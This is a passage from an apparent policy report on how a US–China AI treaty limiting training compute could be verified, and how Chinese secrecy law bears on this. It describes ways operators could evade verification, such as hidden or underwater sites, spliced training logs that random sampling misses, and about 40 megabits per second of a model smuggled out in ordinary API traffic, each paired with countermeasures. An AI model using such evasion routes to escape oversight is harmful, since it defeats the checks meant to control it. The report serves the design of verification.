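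Meter readings would be more precise, but a verifier needs the utility's cooperation to get them. They also don't identify what is using the power. A steady load of 10 MW could come from a data center, a smelter or a paper mill, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some using up to 500 MW. Even at a known AI site, an operator could hide some computation despite an exact reading, as the earlier power calculations showed.

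### Small, dispersed and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single test, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

One site at the 10 MW limit would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, as would the 10,000-chip center in the earlier example. Ten sites at that limit would need only 29 days if the operator could link them efficiently. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

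Current lists of data centers are far from complete, even without concealment. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database may miss many sites under 100 MW, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't work for some Amazon buildings that have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

The Chinese company Highlander already runs commercial data centers under water off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could secretly train a frontier model that way on 100,000 H100s. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Power and cooling would be manageable under water, but technicians could not reach a sealed capsule to make even simple repairs, such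 as reseating a cable. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Satellites would probably miss the heat of a working capsule except in shallow, calm water, but they could be used to monitor the shipyards and cable-laying vessels.

### Sales records outside China

A chip maker's records show which chips it sold, when and to whom. A verifier can add up sales to Chinese buyers and compare the total with what China declares. A few companies could supply most of the evidence, because TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging for frontier AI chips and only three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. Baker and colleagues would also seek evidence from suppliers of other specialized data-center components.

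Sales records are more useful for tracing the owners of chips than for finding the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the chips that remain unattributed worldwide, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very high, since a million of the example chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Sales records also can't be used to trace a chip after a buyer resells or smuggles it, and they list a chip that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia under its foreign owner.

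Chinese chips leave no such record abroad. The foundry SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips, so outsiders have to estimate output from factory capacity and the share of chips that work. The research firm SemiAnalysis put shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or 1.3 million in total. Epoch AI's figures, which Cottier and Bye use, show 1.5 million sales of the 910B and 910C by the end of March 2026. One more quarter of sales could explain the difference, but the two estimates may share sources, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. An error in these estimates would also affect the Horinger figure, which depends on assumptions about which Huawei chips were available.

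### Published weights and API tests

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and see how many are active for each token. A verifier has to take the amount of training text from the developer's report or assume a range. Training a model with 60 billion active parameters, the size in the export example, on 15 to 60 trillion tokens would take between 5.4 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 280 trillion tokens, 19 times the number DeepSeek reported for V3.

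The verifier could therefore be fairly confident that this main training run stayed under the limit. But the calculation leaves out abandoned runs, later training in which the model learns from its own attempts, and any larger model that helped produce the training data. It also can't show which chips were used. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, as the company claims. The weights would not settle that, because training on other chips could have produced much the same model.

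Published weights are more useful for testing what a model can do. The verifier can run tests for dangerous capabilities on its own machines, retrain the model to remove refusals, and repeat the tests, all without the developer knowing.

Tests through an API measure capability too, but only in the version the developer offers. If a model answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly, random variation gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether filters or a weaker public version conceal what the developer's best model can do. The score is also weak evidence of how much computation went into training, since a developer with better methods can reach the same score with fewer chips. Neither approach can test an unreleased model, because it has no public weights or API.

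### Chinese consent and the charge of spying

China's secrecy and data rules mainly regulate people and organizations that hold information and might pass it on. A satellite operator photographing Horinger gets no information from a Chinese holder, so nobody needs permission to disclose anything. Other methods vary in how much they rely on disclosure by such holders.

| Method | Is Chinese approval needed? | Remaining legal risk |
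|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Little for an operator outside China |
| Drone flights, ground sensors or meter readings in China | Yes, in practice | The data may be protected, and collecting it could count as espionage |
| Sales records held abroad | Generally no | A Chinese buyer may claim that its purchases are a commercial secret |
| Published weights | No | Little, if the developer published them lawfully |
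| API tests | No export license under the draft catalogue, as the commerce ministry told Xinhua | The developer can refuse or block the testers |

The second row matters because analysts often want to confirm an estimate on the ground. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images, which would require flights in Chinese airspace. A grid employee who supplied Horinger's electricity records could be disclosing a commercial secret or, if the site is critical infrastructure, important data. Xue Feng's conviction shows the risk of buying detailed site data inside China, even from a commercial seller.

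Chinese officials would face a similar problem if they disputed an outside estimate. To show that Horinger had 60,000 chips and not 113,000, they would have to release a figure that they or Huawei might be protecting.

Governments widely tolerate satellite observation, but it can still look like spying. The images raise the same worries about military targets and export controls as a chip inventory would. Cottier and Bye, for instance, wrote their study to compare China's computing power with America's. Chinese officials may doubt that a foreign government would use such images only to verify an AI agreement.

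In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, which included satellites, and not to obstruct them through deliberate concealment. China could accept a similar clause without handing over any record. The clause would not remove the suspicion, but it would prohibit an operator from roofing over its cooling towers to hide them.

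Such a clause might not protect the written sources that make the images useful. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger uses reported rack occupancy and a local government notice that a building had passed its completion filing. Officials could stop publishing both, just as the army's procurement requests went offline.

### Limits on sites and limits on training runs

An agreement that capped the size of data centers, or froze their construction, could rely heavily on these methods. Verifiers could usually establish that a large site exists, when it started running and, within a factor of about two, how much computing power it has. They would need other evidence to detect small or hidden sites.

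A limit for each company would be harder to check, because the company that owns a building may not be the one using its chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses them.

Images also cannot show whether chips are being used for training or inference. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in the region and use them only to answer users' requests. If it later used them for training, the building could look the same from above.

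Outside observation therefore cannot verify limits on individual training runs. Suppose an agreement caps each run at 10^26 FLOP. In about 71 days, Horinger could carry out either four permitted runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each or one forbidden run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same cooling towers would be running throughout in both cases.

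## Can protected records be checked without foreigners reading them?

To check a limit on individual training runs, a verifier needs evidence from the developer's own records. Researchers have designed several ways to obtain that evidence without the records leaving China or any foreigner reading them. Some work for simple facts such as a chip count, but none yet works for a whole frontier training run.

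Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined most of the main ideas in an early scheme:

1. At random moments, each AI chip copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the data.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its settings, its training data in order and its checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
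3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer shows which transcript led to each hash, and a computer that both sides trust re-runs parts of the transcript to check.
5. The same computer tests whether the run broke the agreed rules and reports only the result.

The inspections would be a fairly small job. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. By Shavit's calculation, examining about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run at least twice the limit within 30 days. But the scheme needs security features that many existing chips lack and a reliable way to show that a transcript is genuine, which Shavit left as an open problem.

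Later researchers have mostly worked on the parts separately. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What leaves the site | What both sides must trust | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a record | A code of about 32 bytes | A public hash function | Almost free; usable now |
| Re-running random segments | Pass or fail | A jointly secured computing cluster | A few percent of the training cost, plus storage; prototypes only |
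| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof, typically of a few megabytes or less | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Practical for simple sums; far too slow for a frontier training run |
| Chips that sign usage reports | Signed totals or certificates | The chip's designer, manufacturer and system software | Could require replacing chips; needs more research for large clusters |
| Network monitor | Hashes of the traffic | Physical control of the site, but no shared processor | Fairly cheap to develop; nobody has built the hardware |
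| Yes-or-no device | One answer per question | The device and its program | Nuclear versions are still in research; a few pilots for AI |

### Committing to a record before anyone checks it

A cryptographic commitment fixes a record's content without revealing it. The developer runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and gives the verifier the code. Changing a single digit in the record would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same code. If the developer later produces the record, anyone who has it can recompute the hash and check it against the original code.

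A plain hash does not protect a record that has few possible values. Suppose an operator commits to its chip count by sending the hash of "12,000". A verifier who knows the count is below 1 million can hash every number from 0 to 999,999 and see which hash matches. An ordinary laptop can do this in about a second. The operator should therefore choose a long random number, keep it secret, and hash it together with the count. If the random number has 256 bits, the verifier would have to try about 10^77 possibilities for each count. To open the commitment, the operator reveals both the count and the random number.

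Large files can need this protection too. A verifier could hash its own copy of a public dataset and, if the result matched a plain hash from the developer, learn that the developer had used it. A model's unreleased weights don't carry this risk, because nobody could guess them.

If a developer sends a separate commitment for each part of a log, the number and timing of the commitments could also reveal how long the run lasted. A developer with 10,000 log segments can avoid this by hashing the commitments in pairs, repeating the process with the results until one hash is left, and sending only that hash. To prove later that a segment belonged to the log, the developer needs to show only that segment, its random number and 14 other hashes.

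Committing to a record does not make it true. An operator with 20,000 chips can commit to a count of 12,000, and the verifier will not notice until someone counts the chips. But if every site commits before the verifier chooses a few to visit, an operator cannot adjust its figures after learning which sites will be inspected.

The method's main advantage is that developers can start immediately. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashes of the transcripts from their large runs. A Chinese developer could do this before any agreement existed, and the two governments could decide later who would check the records and how.

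### Re-running random parts of a training run

To check a training log, the verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random. A trusted cluster loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair, trains it on the data that the log lists next, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The segment passes if the difference is small enough.

A modest number of these checks can catch widespread falsification. If 1% of the segments in a log are false, each randomly chosen segment has a 99% chance of being genuine, and the chance that 300 of them are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Re-running 300 segments therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, whether the log has 10,000 segments or 10 million. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to network records and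 calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting falsification if 0.1% of the records were false.

Random sampling is much less likely to catch a single false segment. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, checking 300 at random will miss it 97% of the time. A developer could exploit this by joining the records of two different runs, so that the only false segment is the one where they meet. Baker and colleagues suggest catching these joins by running tests that take little compute on every segment, for instance looking for a sudden jump in how much the weights change.

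The computation needed to check the log depends on how many segments the developer divides it into. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would need almost three months. With 100,000 segments, re-running 300 would take about nine days.

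But shorter segments mean more checkpoints to store. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, a checkpoint might take up 20 terabytes, including the optimizer's working values, which are needed to resume training. At the 2024 price that Baker and colleagues use, $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, storing 10,000 checkpoints would cost about $9 million and storing 100,000 would cost about $90 million. The training run itself would cost about $140 million at their price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer would therefore probably prefer fewer checkpoints and a larger trusted cluster.

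Re-running a segment rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is hard to use in training systems built for speed. It compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and allows for the normal variation found in tests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that also accepts small differences. The company doing the training records hashes of each block of work, and its client re-runs chosen blocks inside a secure processor. The blocks are independent, so several processors can check them at once.

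Any tolerance leaves some room to cheat, so exact repetition would be better where possible. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software that makes its V4 model's computations repeat exactly, apparently with little loss of speed.

A successful re-run shows that the log *could* have produced the model, but not that it did. A developer might construct a false log that leads to the right weights. To make this harder, the verifier can require the developer to generate the starting weights by a public procedure and to commit to the settings and the order of the data before training begins. Shavit adds that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, because the developer has to commit to a log before it knows how they will examine it. None of these defenses is mathematically guaranteed to work. Committing to the data in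 advance also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Frontier developers now rely heavily on such training.

The cluster could be in China. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers while the host controls everything that leaves the building, so neither side would need to trust the other's guards. The host would block radio signals, stop staff from taking storage devices out, and limit the results to an agreed amount of information.

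They would still disagree about the chips. American chips for a cluster in China would probably need a US export license, and the Chinese side might suspect that they contain hidden functions. The verifier would suspect the same of Chinese chips. It could ask the developer to convert its code to run on other hardware, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

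*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to check training as it happens. Ordinary older chips do most of the computation, while a secure processor recomputes a few randomly chosen steps. The processor stops the run if its results differ too much from theirs, and otherwise issues a certificate at the end. The certificate covers privacy protections, not a limit on computation, but the same approach could help with the many AI chips that have no security features of their own.

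### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about a committed record is true without revealing the record. The developer computes the proof on its own machines and the verifier checks it on a laptop, so they don't need a trusted cluster.

Checking records without reading them already works well for simple arithmetic. A developer could commit to the chip-hours in each of 10,000 log segments, then prove that they add up to less than 69 million. The verifier would not learn the total or any single entry. But the proof covers only the committed numbers, so the verifier still needs another way to find out whether they are accurate.

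Proofs about a model's behavior take much more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Committing first prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the test. The lead author and several colleagues are at Peking University, and another works for a China Telecom subsidiary, so Chinese institutions have the expertise to work on such methods.

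For a model with 13 billion parameters, computing the proof took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, which the researchers measured separately. If the time to compute a proof grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters would need about seven hours for each text of 512 tokens.

The system has drawbacks for an AI agreement. The developer sees the test questions, so inspectors would have to reveal how they test for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The auditor also needs to know the model's architecture. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues left that out because proving every training step takes too long. They cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step of training VGG-11, a small image-recognition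 model.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves training steps, but only for fine-tuning that changes a small add-on to the model. Each 2,048-token step took about 17 seconds to prove, or roughly 47 hours for 10,000 steps, and the final proof was 4.1 megabytes. At that speed, proving training on 40 trillion tokens would take one machine more than 10,000 years, and proving changes to all the weights would take at least several times as long. For now, a verifier can use zero-knowledge proofs for totals and perhaps for small models, but has to rely on sampling for the training run.

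### Chips that sign reports of their own use

A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. That software can record what the chip does and sign the record with a secret key built into the chip. The operator then passes on the signed certificate, which might contain only the number of chip-hours, or be evidence that a committed model came from committed data and code. The chip could also keep a secure count of the certificates it issues, so that an operator couldn't hide one by deleting it.

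A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted while a program uses it. Both sides inspect the program in advance, and the hardware is supposed to stop anything else from reading the data. Baker and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Both sides would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, which is a serious obstacle between China and the United States. Chinese regulators have raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20. Huawei has also worked on confidential computing, but an American verifier would probably be just as wary of a certificate signed by a Huawei chip.

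The security record of such features is also a concern. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the H100's version suits limited tasks on a single chip better than a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips together.

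Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, instead put the security in a separate device that both sides have examined. The device sits beside the AI chips and reads the data passing between them. Manufacturers could add some versions to existing equipment, but the strongest would require redesigning the hardware around the chip. According to Baker and colleagues, a single device could fill a 1-terabyte drive with this data in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples or analyze the data immediately.

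Some versions also stop the chips from running forbidden work. China would probably be more willing to accept a device that only reports than one that could shut down its data centers in a dispute.

### Monitors on the network

A monitor on a data center's outside connections could show whether the traffic matches the work the operator declared. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one called a Secure Gateway Device. It rewrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the operator supplies the data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work accounts for it.

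The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Each side installs its own components and monitors the other's through passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fiber without any computing, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

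Nobody has yet built a demonstration device, which Cankaya and colleagues expect to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest parts. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical data-center link, but they cite existing equipment that can rewrite traffic at the higher speed.

The monitor checks what enters and leaves the building, not what the chips compute, so it could miss an operator training a forbidden model and using it on site. The operator could also smuggle the model out. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits per second in its ordinary answers to users, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. The verifier also has to be sure that there are no other cables and that nobody carries disks out.

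*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes similar "digital perimeters" around computing clusters. Its assumptions about both the technology and the politics are deliberately pessimistic, so the proposal suits an agreement between rivals better than a design that depends on goodwill would.

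### Yes-or-no devices from warhead inspection

Nuclear experts have long worked on a similar problem. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that existing verification counts warheads indirectly, by counting the missiles and other vehicles that carry them. A limit on the warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design.

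The usual answer is an information barrier. An instrument measures an object's radiation, sealed electronics analyze the measurement, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. An attribute system checks general properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium. A template system compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Chinese weapons scientists know this field well. Yan works at an institute of China's nuclear weapons laboratory. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy argue in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025) that a template can leak sensitive information and works only for warheads of the same design. They propose training a neural network on simulated measurements to recognize a real warhead without a template. The Star reported in *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025)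 that the researchers had completed only the first step. The work still shows that Chinese institutions are willing to study ways to answer a foreign inspector's question without revealing the underlying secret.

Some designs go further and never record the secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a test with energetic neutrons that never measures the sensitive information, so the electronics contain none that needs protecting.

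For AI, the developer could load a training log into a sealed computer running a program that both sides had read. The program would add up the computation and show a green light if the total was below the limit. Unlike a warhead's radiation, which can be measured directly, the log comes from the developer, who could falsify it. The computer would therefore also have to check the log against earlier commitments and re-run some of the recorded computation.

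The two sides should also agree in advance on the number of questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible values, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find an exact chip count below 1 million. A single question about an agreed limit reveals very little unless the true figure is close to that limit.

### Whether the output is itself protected

No Chinese law, published ruling or official guidance appears to say whether a record's protection extends to a commitment to that record or an answer computed from it. Article 4 of the State Secrets Law calls for both technical and administrative protection and for making reasonable use of information easier. An official who wanted to approve these methods could cite it, but it doesn't settle the question.

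The closest test for state secrets is in the 2025 classification rules, which bar derivative classification of output that does not summarize, compile or elaborate on the classified content. A commitment made with a long random number arguably does none of these, because nobody can connect it with a particular record without that number. But anyone can work out a chip count from a plain hash of it, so officials could reasonably treat the hash as a copy of the count.

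Officials might object that someone could break the hash function during the decades that a record can stay secret. The developer could address most of this concern by making the random number much longer than the hash. Many combinations of count and random number would then produce the same hash, so even unlimited computing power should not reveal which count was real. The existence of a commitment can still reveal information. For example, a commitment from a laboratory that had never declared any computing would suggest that the laboratory had some.

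A yes-or-no answer is harder to defend, because even "this run stayed below the limit" summarizes the log. Whether the answer discloses a secret depends largely on which part of the project is secret. If the sponsoring ministry has marked only the model's purpose and training data as secret points, the answer reveals neither. If it has marked the amount of computation, the answer discloses part of the secret, and the ministry would have to consent before an inspector learned it. A zero-knowledge proof raises the same issue, since the verifier also learns that a particular statement about the record is true.

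The exclusion covers only derivative classification. A ministry could still classify inspection results in their own right if a secrecy-scope catalogue listed them. Any advance ruling the host government obtained should therefore settle the form of the answers and cover failures as well as passes, because officials would be far more tempted to classify a result that showed a violation.

The other regimes are easier to satisfy:

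- Leaking a properly made commitment should cause none of the harm that makes data important, and leaking a single pass would cause very little. But an inspector overseas who sent questions to a sealed computer in China would arguably be making the kind of query that the draft car-data guide counts as an export. It would be safer for the Chinese operator to run an agreed check and send out the result.
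- A pass-or-fail result contains much less of the technology than a model's answers through an API, which need no export license, so it should not need one either.
- A result that a Chinese agency produces could be a work secret, so the agency would need authority to release it.
- For commercial secrets, the owner can simply agree to the method.

### Foreign equipment and approved cryptography

The equipment used for checking is a bigger legal obstacle than the answers it produces. If officials had classified a training log, the trusted cluster that re-ran parts of the logged training would have to qualify as a classified system and pass the official inspection. But the verifier would supply the computers and its staff would operate them.

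China's 2007 rules on grading the security of information systems make this even less likely. They appear to remain in force, although newer laws cover many of the same matters. *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), in DigiChina's English translation, states that security products in classified systems should in principle be Chinese and must pass tests by an authorized body. The rules also bar the use of imported cryptographic products to protect the systems they cover. Article 3 of the Chinese text gives the supervision of secrecy and cryptography to separate authorities, so a foreign device would probably need approval from both.

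"In principle" allows exceptions, and no published rule covers a device that a foreign government installs to verify a treaty. But officials have little reason to exempt equipment designed so they cannot control it.

China's cryptography rules could prevent a foreign verifier from checking the code used to make a commitment. The Cryptography Law of 2019 reserves two classes, core and ordinary cryptography, for protecting state secrets, and makes both classes state secrets themselves. Commercial cryptography, whose methods can be public, protects other information. If officials decided that a commitment "protects" the secret record behind it, the developer would have to use a secret method. Officials could avoid this by treating the commitment as a statement about the record, while the record stayed on a classified system with its usual protection. No authority has chosen between these readings.

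For unclassified records, the developer can use SM3, China's national hash standard. The algorithm is public, so a foreign verifier can compute it too. The developer could also publish two commitments, one made with SM3 and one with SHA-256, the common American standard. If it used a separate random number for each, it would have to break both hash functions to cheat.

Foreign devices are also more realistic at unclassified sites, though some imported encryption equipment needs a license, and the limits on testing critical infrastructure might apply to a network monitor. At a site with both civilian and military halls, the operator could put the monitor on the civilian network only, but the verifier would then learn nothing about a military hall with no outside connection.

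For classified records, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs are the methods most likely to win approval, because the Chinese side can compute both on its own approved machines. A yes-or-no device might be acceptable if China built it. For example, a Chinese institute could make ten identical devices, and the verifier could choose five at random to take apart. If those five were clean, the other five could enter the classified system. The verifier would have to choose before anyone used the devices, because it could not take a device home for examination after the device had processed a state secret.

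## Could China lawfully authorize disclosure under a treaty?

Chinese law already provides several ways to show protected information to foreigners, and China has admitted chemical and nuclear inspectors for decades. But the law has no ordinary procedure for disclosing core data or technologies whose export is prohibited. The government would have to change its rules before inspectors could take either abroad.

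### Five legal routes

| Route | Key words | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a state secret to a foreigner | "Review and assessment"; "confidentiality agreement" | The public texts no longer name the approving authority | Top-secret files stay in China unless the state provides otherwise |
| Declassification | Officials must declassify "promptly" once publication would do no harm | The body that classified the secret, or its superior | It ends secrecy for everyone |
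| Article 36 of the Data Security Law | "Treaties" or "equality and reciprocity" | "Competent authorities", which the article doesn't name | It covers only foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies |
| Export license | Restricted technology needs a "license" | Commerce authorities, with the science and technology authorities | Prohibited technology cannot get one |
| Legislation to implement a treaty | Terms that differ from Chinese law need ratification | The National People's Congress Standing Committee | It needs a decision by the top leadership |

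The 2010 State Secrets Law required an organization to get approval from the responsible State Council or provincial department before giving a foreigner a state secret. NPC Observer's chart shows that Article 37 of the 2024 law replaced this requirement with a reference to "relevant state provisions". The implementing regulation requires a review and a confidentiality agreement but doesn't specify who must approve the disclosure. The same departments probably still decide, under internal rules.

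An inspector with approval would still work under strict conditions. The regulation allows people to read classified material only in approved places, and the host must record the name of anyone who sees a file classified as secret or top secret. Copying or taking notes from a top-secret file requires the consent of the classifying body or its superior. Site visits need separate permission because Article 40 of the law forbids opening military zones and other closed sites without approval.

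Declassification is simpler for a single figure. Under Article 20, when a body decides to publish a secret that arose in its own work, official publication declassifies it. A ministry could publish a site's chip total this way and keep the rest of the file secret. Declassifying weights would go too far, because the inspectorate needs at most one confidential copy and the state would lose its secrecy protection against everyone else.

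Article 36 of the Data Security Law is a poor basis for disclosing data to inspectors under a treaty. It requires the Chinese authorities to follow treaties or the principle of reciprocity when handling data requests from foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies. It also forbids anyone in China to give such bodies data stored there without approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. An international inspectorate is arguably neither kind of body, so the article would neither authorize nor restrict disclosure to it. Giving data to inspectors from the US Commerce Department, which enforces chip export controls, would probably require approval. The article does not waive the security assessment for important data.

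The Personal Information Protection Law lets a treaty set its own conditions for sending personal information abroad, so a treaty could determine how inspectors receive staff names. The Data Security Law has no similar clause for important data.

Getting an export license usually takes two steps. The authorities first have 30 working days to review the application, and the exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party until the authorities approve it in principle. They then have 15 working days to decide on the license itself. The two steps can take nine weeks in total, so inspectors would need either a standing license or an automatic one.

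### Prohibited technology and core data

None of these approvals permits disclosure of a prohibited technology. Under the draft catalogue, for example, the developer of a commercial model trained on core data would have no license to apply for, even with a confidentiality agreement.

The ban is fairly easy to change, however. In the commerce ministry's October interview, the spokesperson cited Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, under which the ministry and other State Council departments draw up and adjust the catalogue. They could add a note exempting transfers to a treaty inspectorate without going to the legislature. The regular adjustments the spokesperson promised, though, are meant to remove technology that is no longer advanced.

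The Cyberspace Administration and the bodies above it would have to create a similar exception for core data. Until both exceptions exist, inspectors would have to examine such a model inside China, using a method that didn't transfer the technology or give them access to the data.

### Legislation to implement a treaty

Signing a treaty would not clearly override the State Secrets Law. China's constitution does not specify whether treaties prevail over ordinary statutes, and the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 says that carrying out a treaty must not harm sovereignty, security or the public interest. An official could cite that clause to refuse an inspector. It would be safer for the Standing Committee to ratify the treaty and then pass a law listing what inspectors may see.

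Changing the law need not take long. Legislators passed the current State Secrets Law about four months after publishing the draft. Some exceptions would be even easier to make. For example, a new State Council rule could probably exempt inspectors from the ban on carrying top-secret material abroad.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for disclosure under a treaty. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare certain civilian chemical plants, which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit. China has one of the world's largest chemical industries and has hosted several hundred inspections, probably about 600 by the early 2020s. Some were at sites holding chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned during the Second World War. China also declared its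 own former chemical weapons production facilities.

China provided for OPCW inspections through rules for the chemical industry, without amending its secrecy law. A State Council regulation of December 1995 required companies to report their production and use of controlled chemicals and accept official supervision. The Standing Committee approved ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention a year later. A national office, now in the industry ministry, collects the declarations and deals with the OPCW. Legislators didn't revise the State Secrets Law of 1988 until 2010, so the inspections evidently did not require an amendment.

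The convention also has rules for handling information from companies and governments. A member state marks its declarations as confidential, and the OPCW stores them under one of three protection levels. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Inspectors have the same personal inviolability as diplomats, and it extends to their papers. An AI treaty with the same inviolability clause would largely remove, for inspectors, the danger Xue Feng faced, that officials would decide after the fact that a file was secret. It would not protect the Chinese engineer who opened the file, so the implementing law should.

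Routine inspections are infrequent. For most types of plant, the convention caps a country's yearly inspections at three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. Under the same formula, a country that declared 300 data centers would receive at most 18 inspections a year, an average of about one per center every 17 years.

Domestic law can also narrow access. When the United States implemented the convention in 1998, Congress barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis and let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. China would probably want equivalent exceptions in an AI agreement.

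### Nuclear safeguards

China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 1989, is a weaker precedent. It lets the agency inspect civilian nuclear facilities in China, but China chooses which ones to offer and may withdraw them, and the agency inspects only a few. The agreement doesn't limit China's arsenal, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state. An additional protocol, in force since 2002, mostly covers China's nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

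One of those facilities, the enrichment plant at Hanzhong, uses Russian centrifuges whose design Russia wanted to protect. In the 1990s, China, Russia and the agency worked out an inspection method. Inspectors can account for the uranium entering and leaving such a plant without learning how the centrifuges work. Similarly, inspectors could monitor a data center's chips, power and connections without examining the AI models.

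### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, including a military one. The host must admit the inspectors but can use managed access to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may

- remove sensitive papers and cover displays and equipment
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present
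- ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden area is not being used for a violation. The inspectors report how far the host cooperated, and the member states judge the result.

China has accepted several hundred scheduled inspections of declared sites. But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so this record gives little evidence of how China would treat an unwelcome request to enter a military building.

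### Why a model is harder to protect than a chemical plant

Inspectors could copy model weights in full, whereas an inspector who walks through a chemical plant may learn a good deal but can't leave with a working copy of it. At one gigabyte per second, copying the 2.8-terabyte model in the export example would take about 47 minutes, well within the 84 hours a challenge inspection can last. A confidentiality agreement can provide penalties for leaking a copy, but no way to retrieve it.

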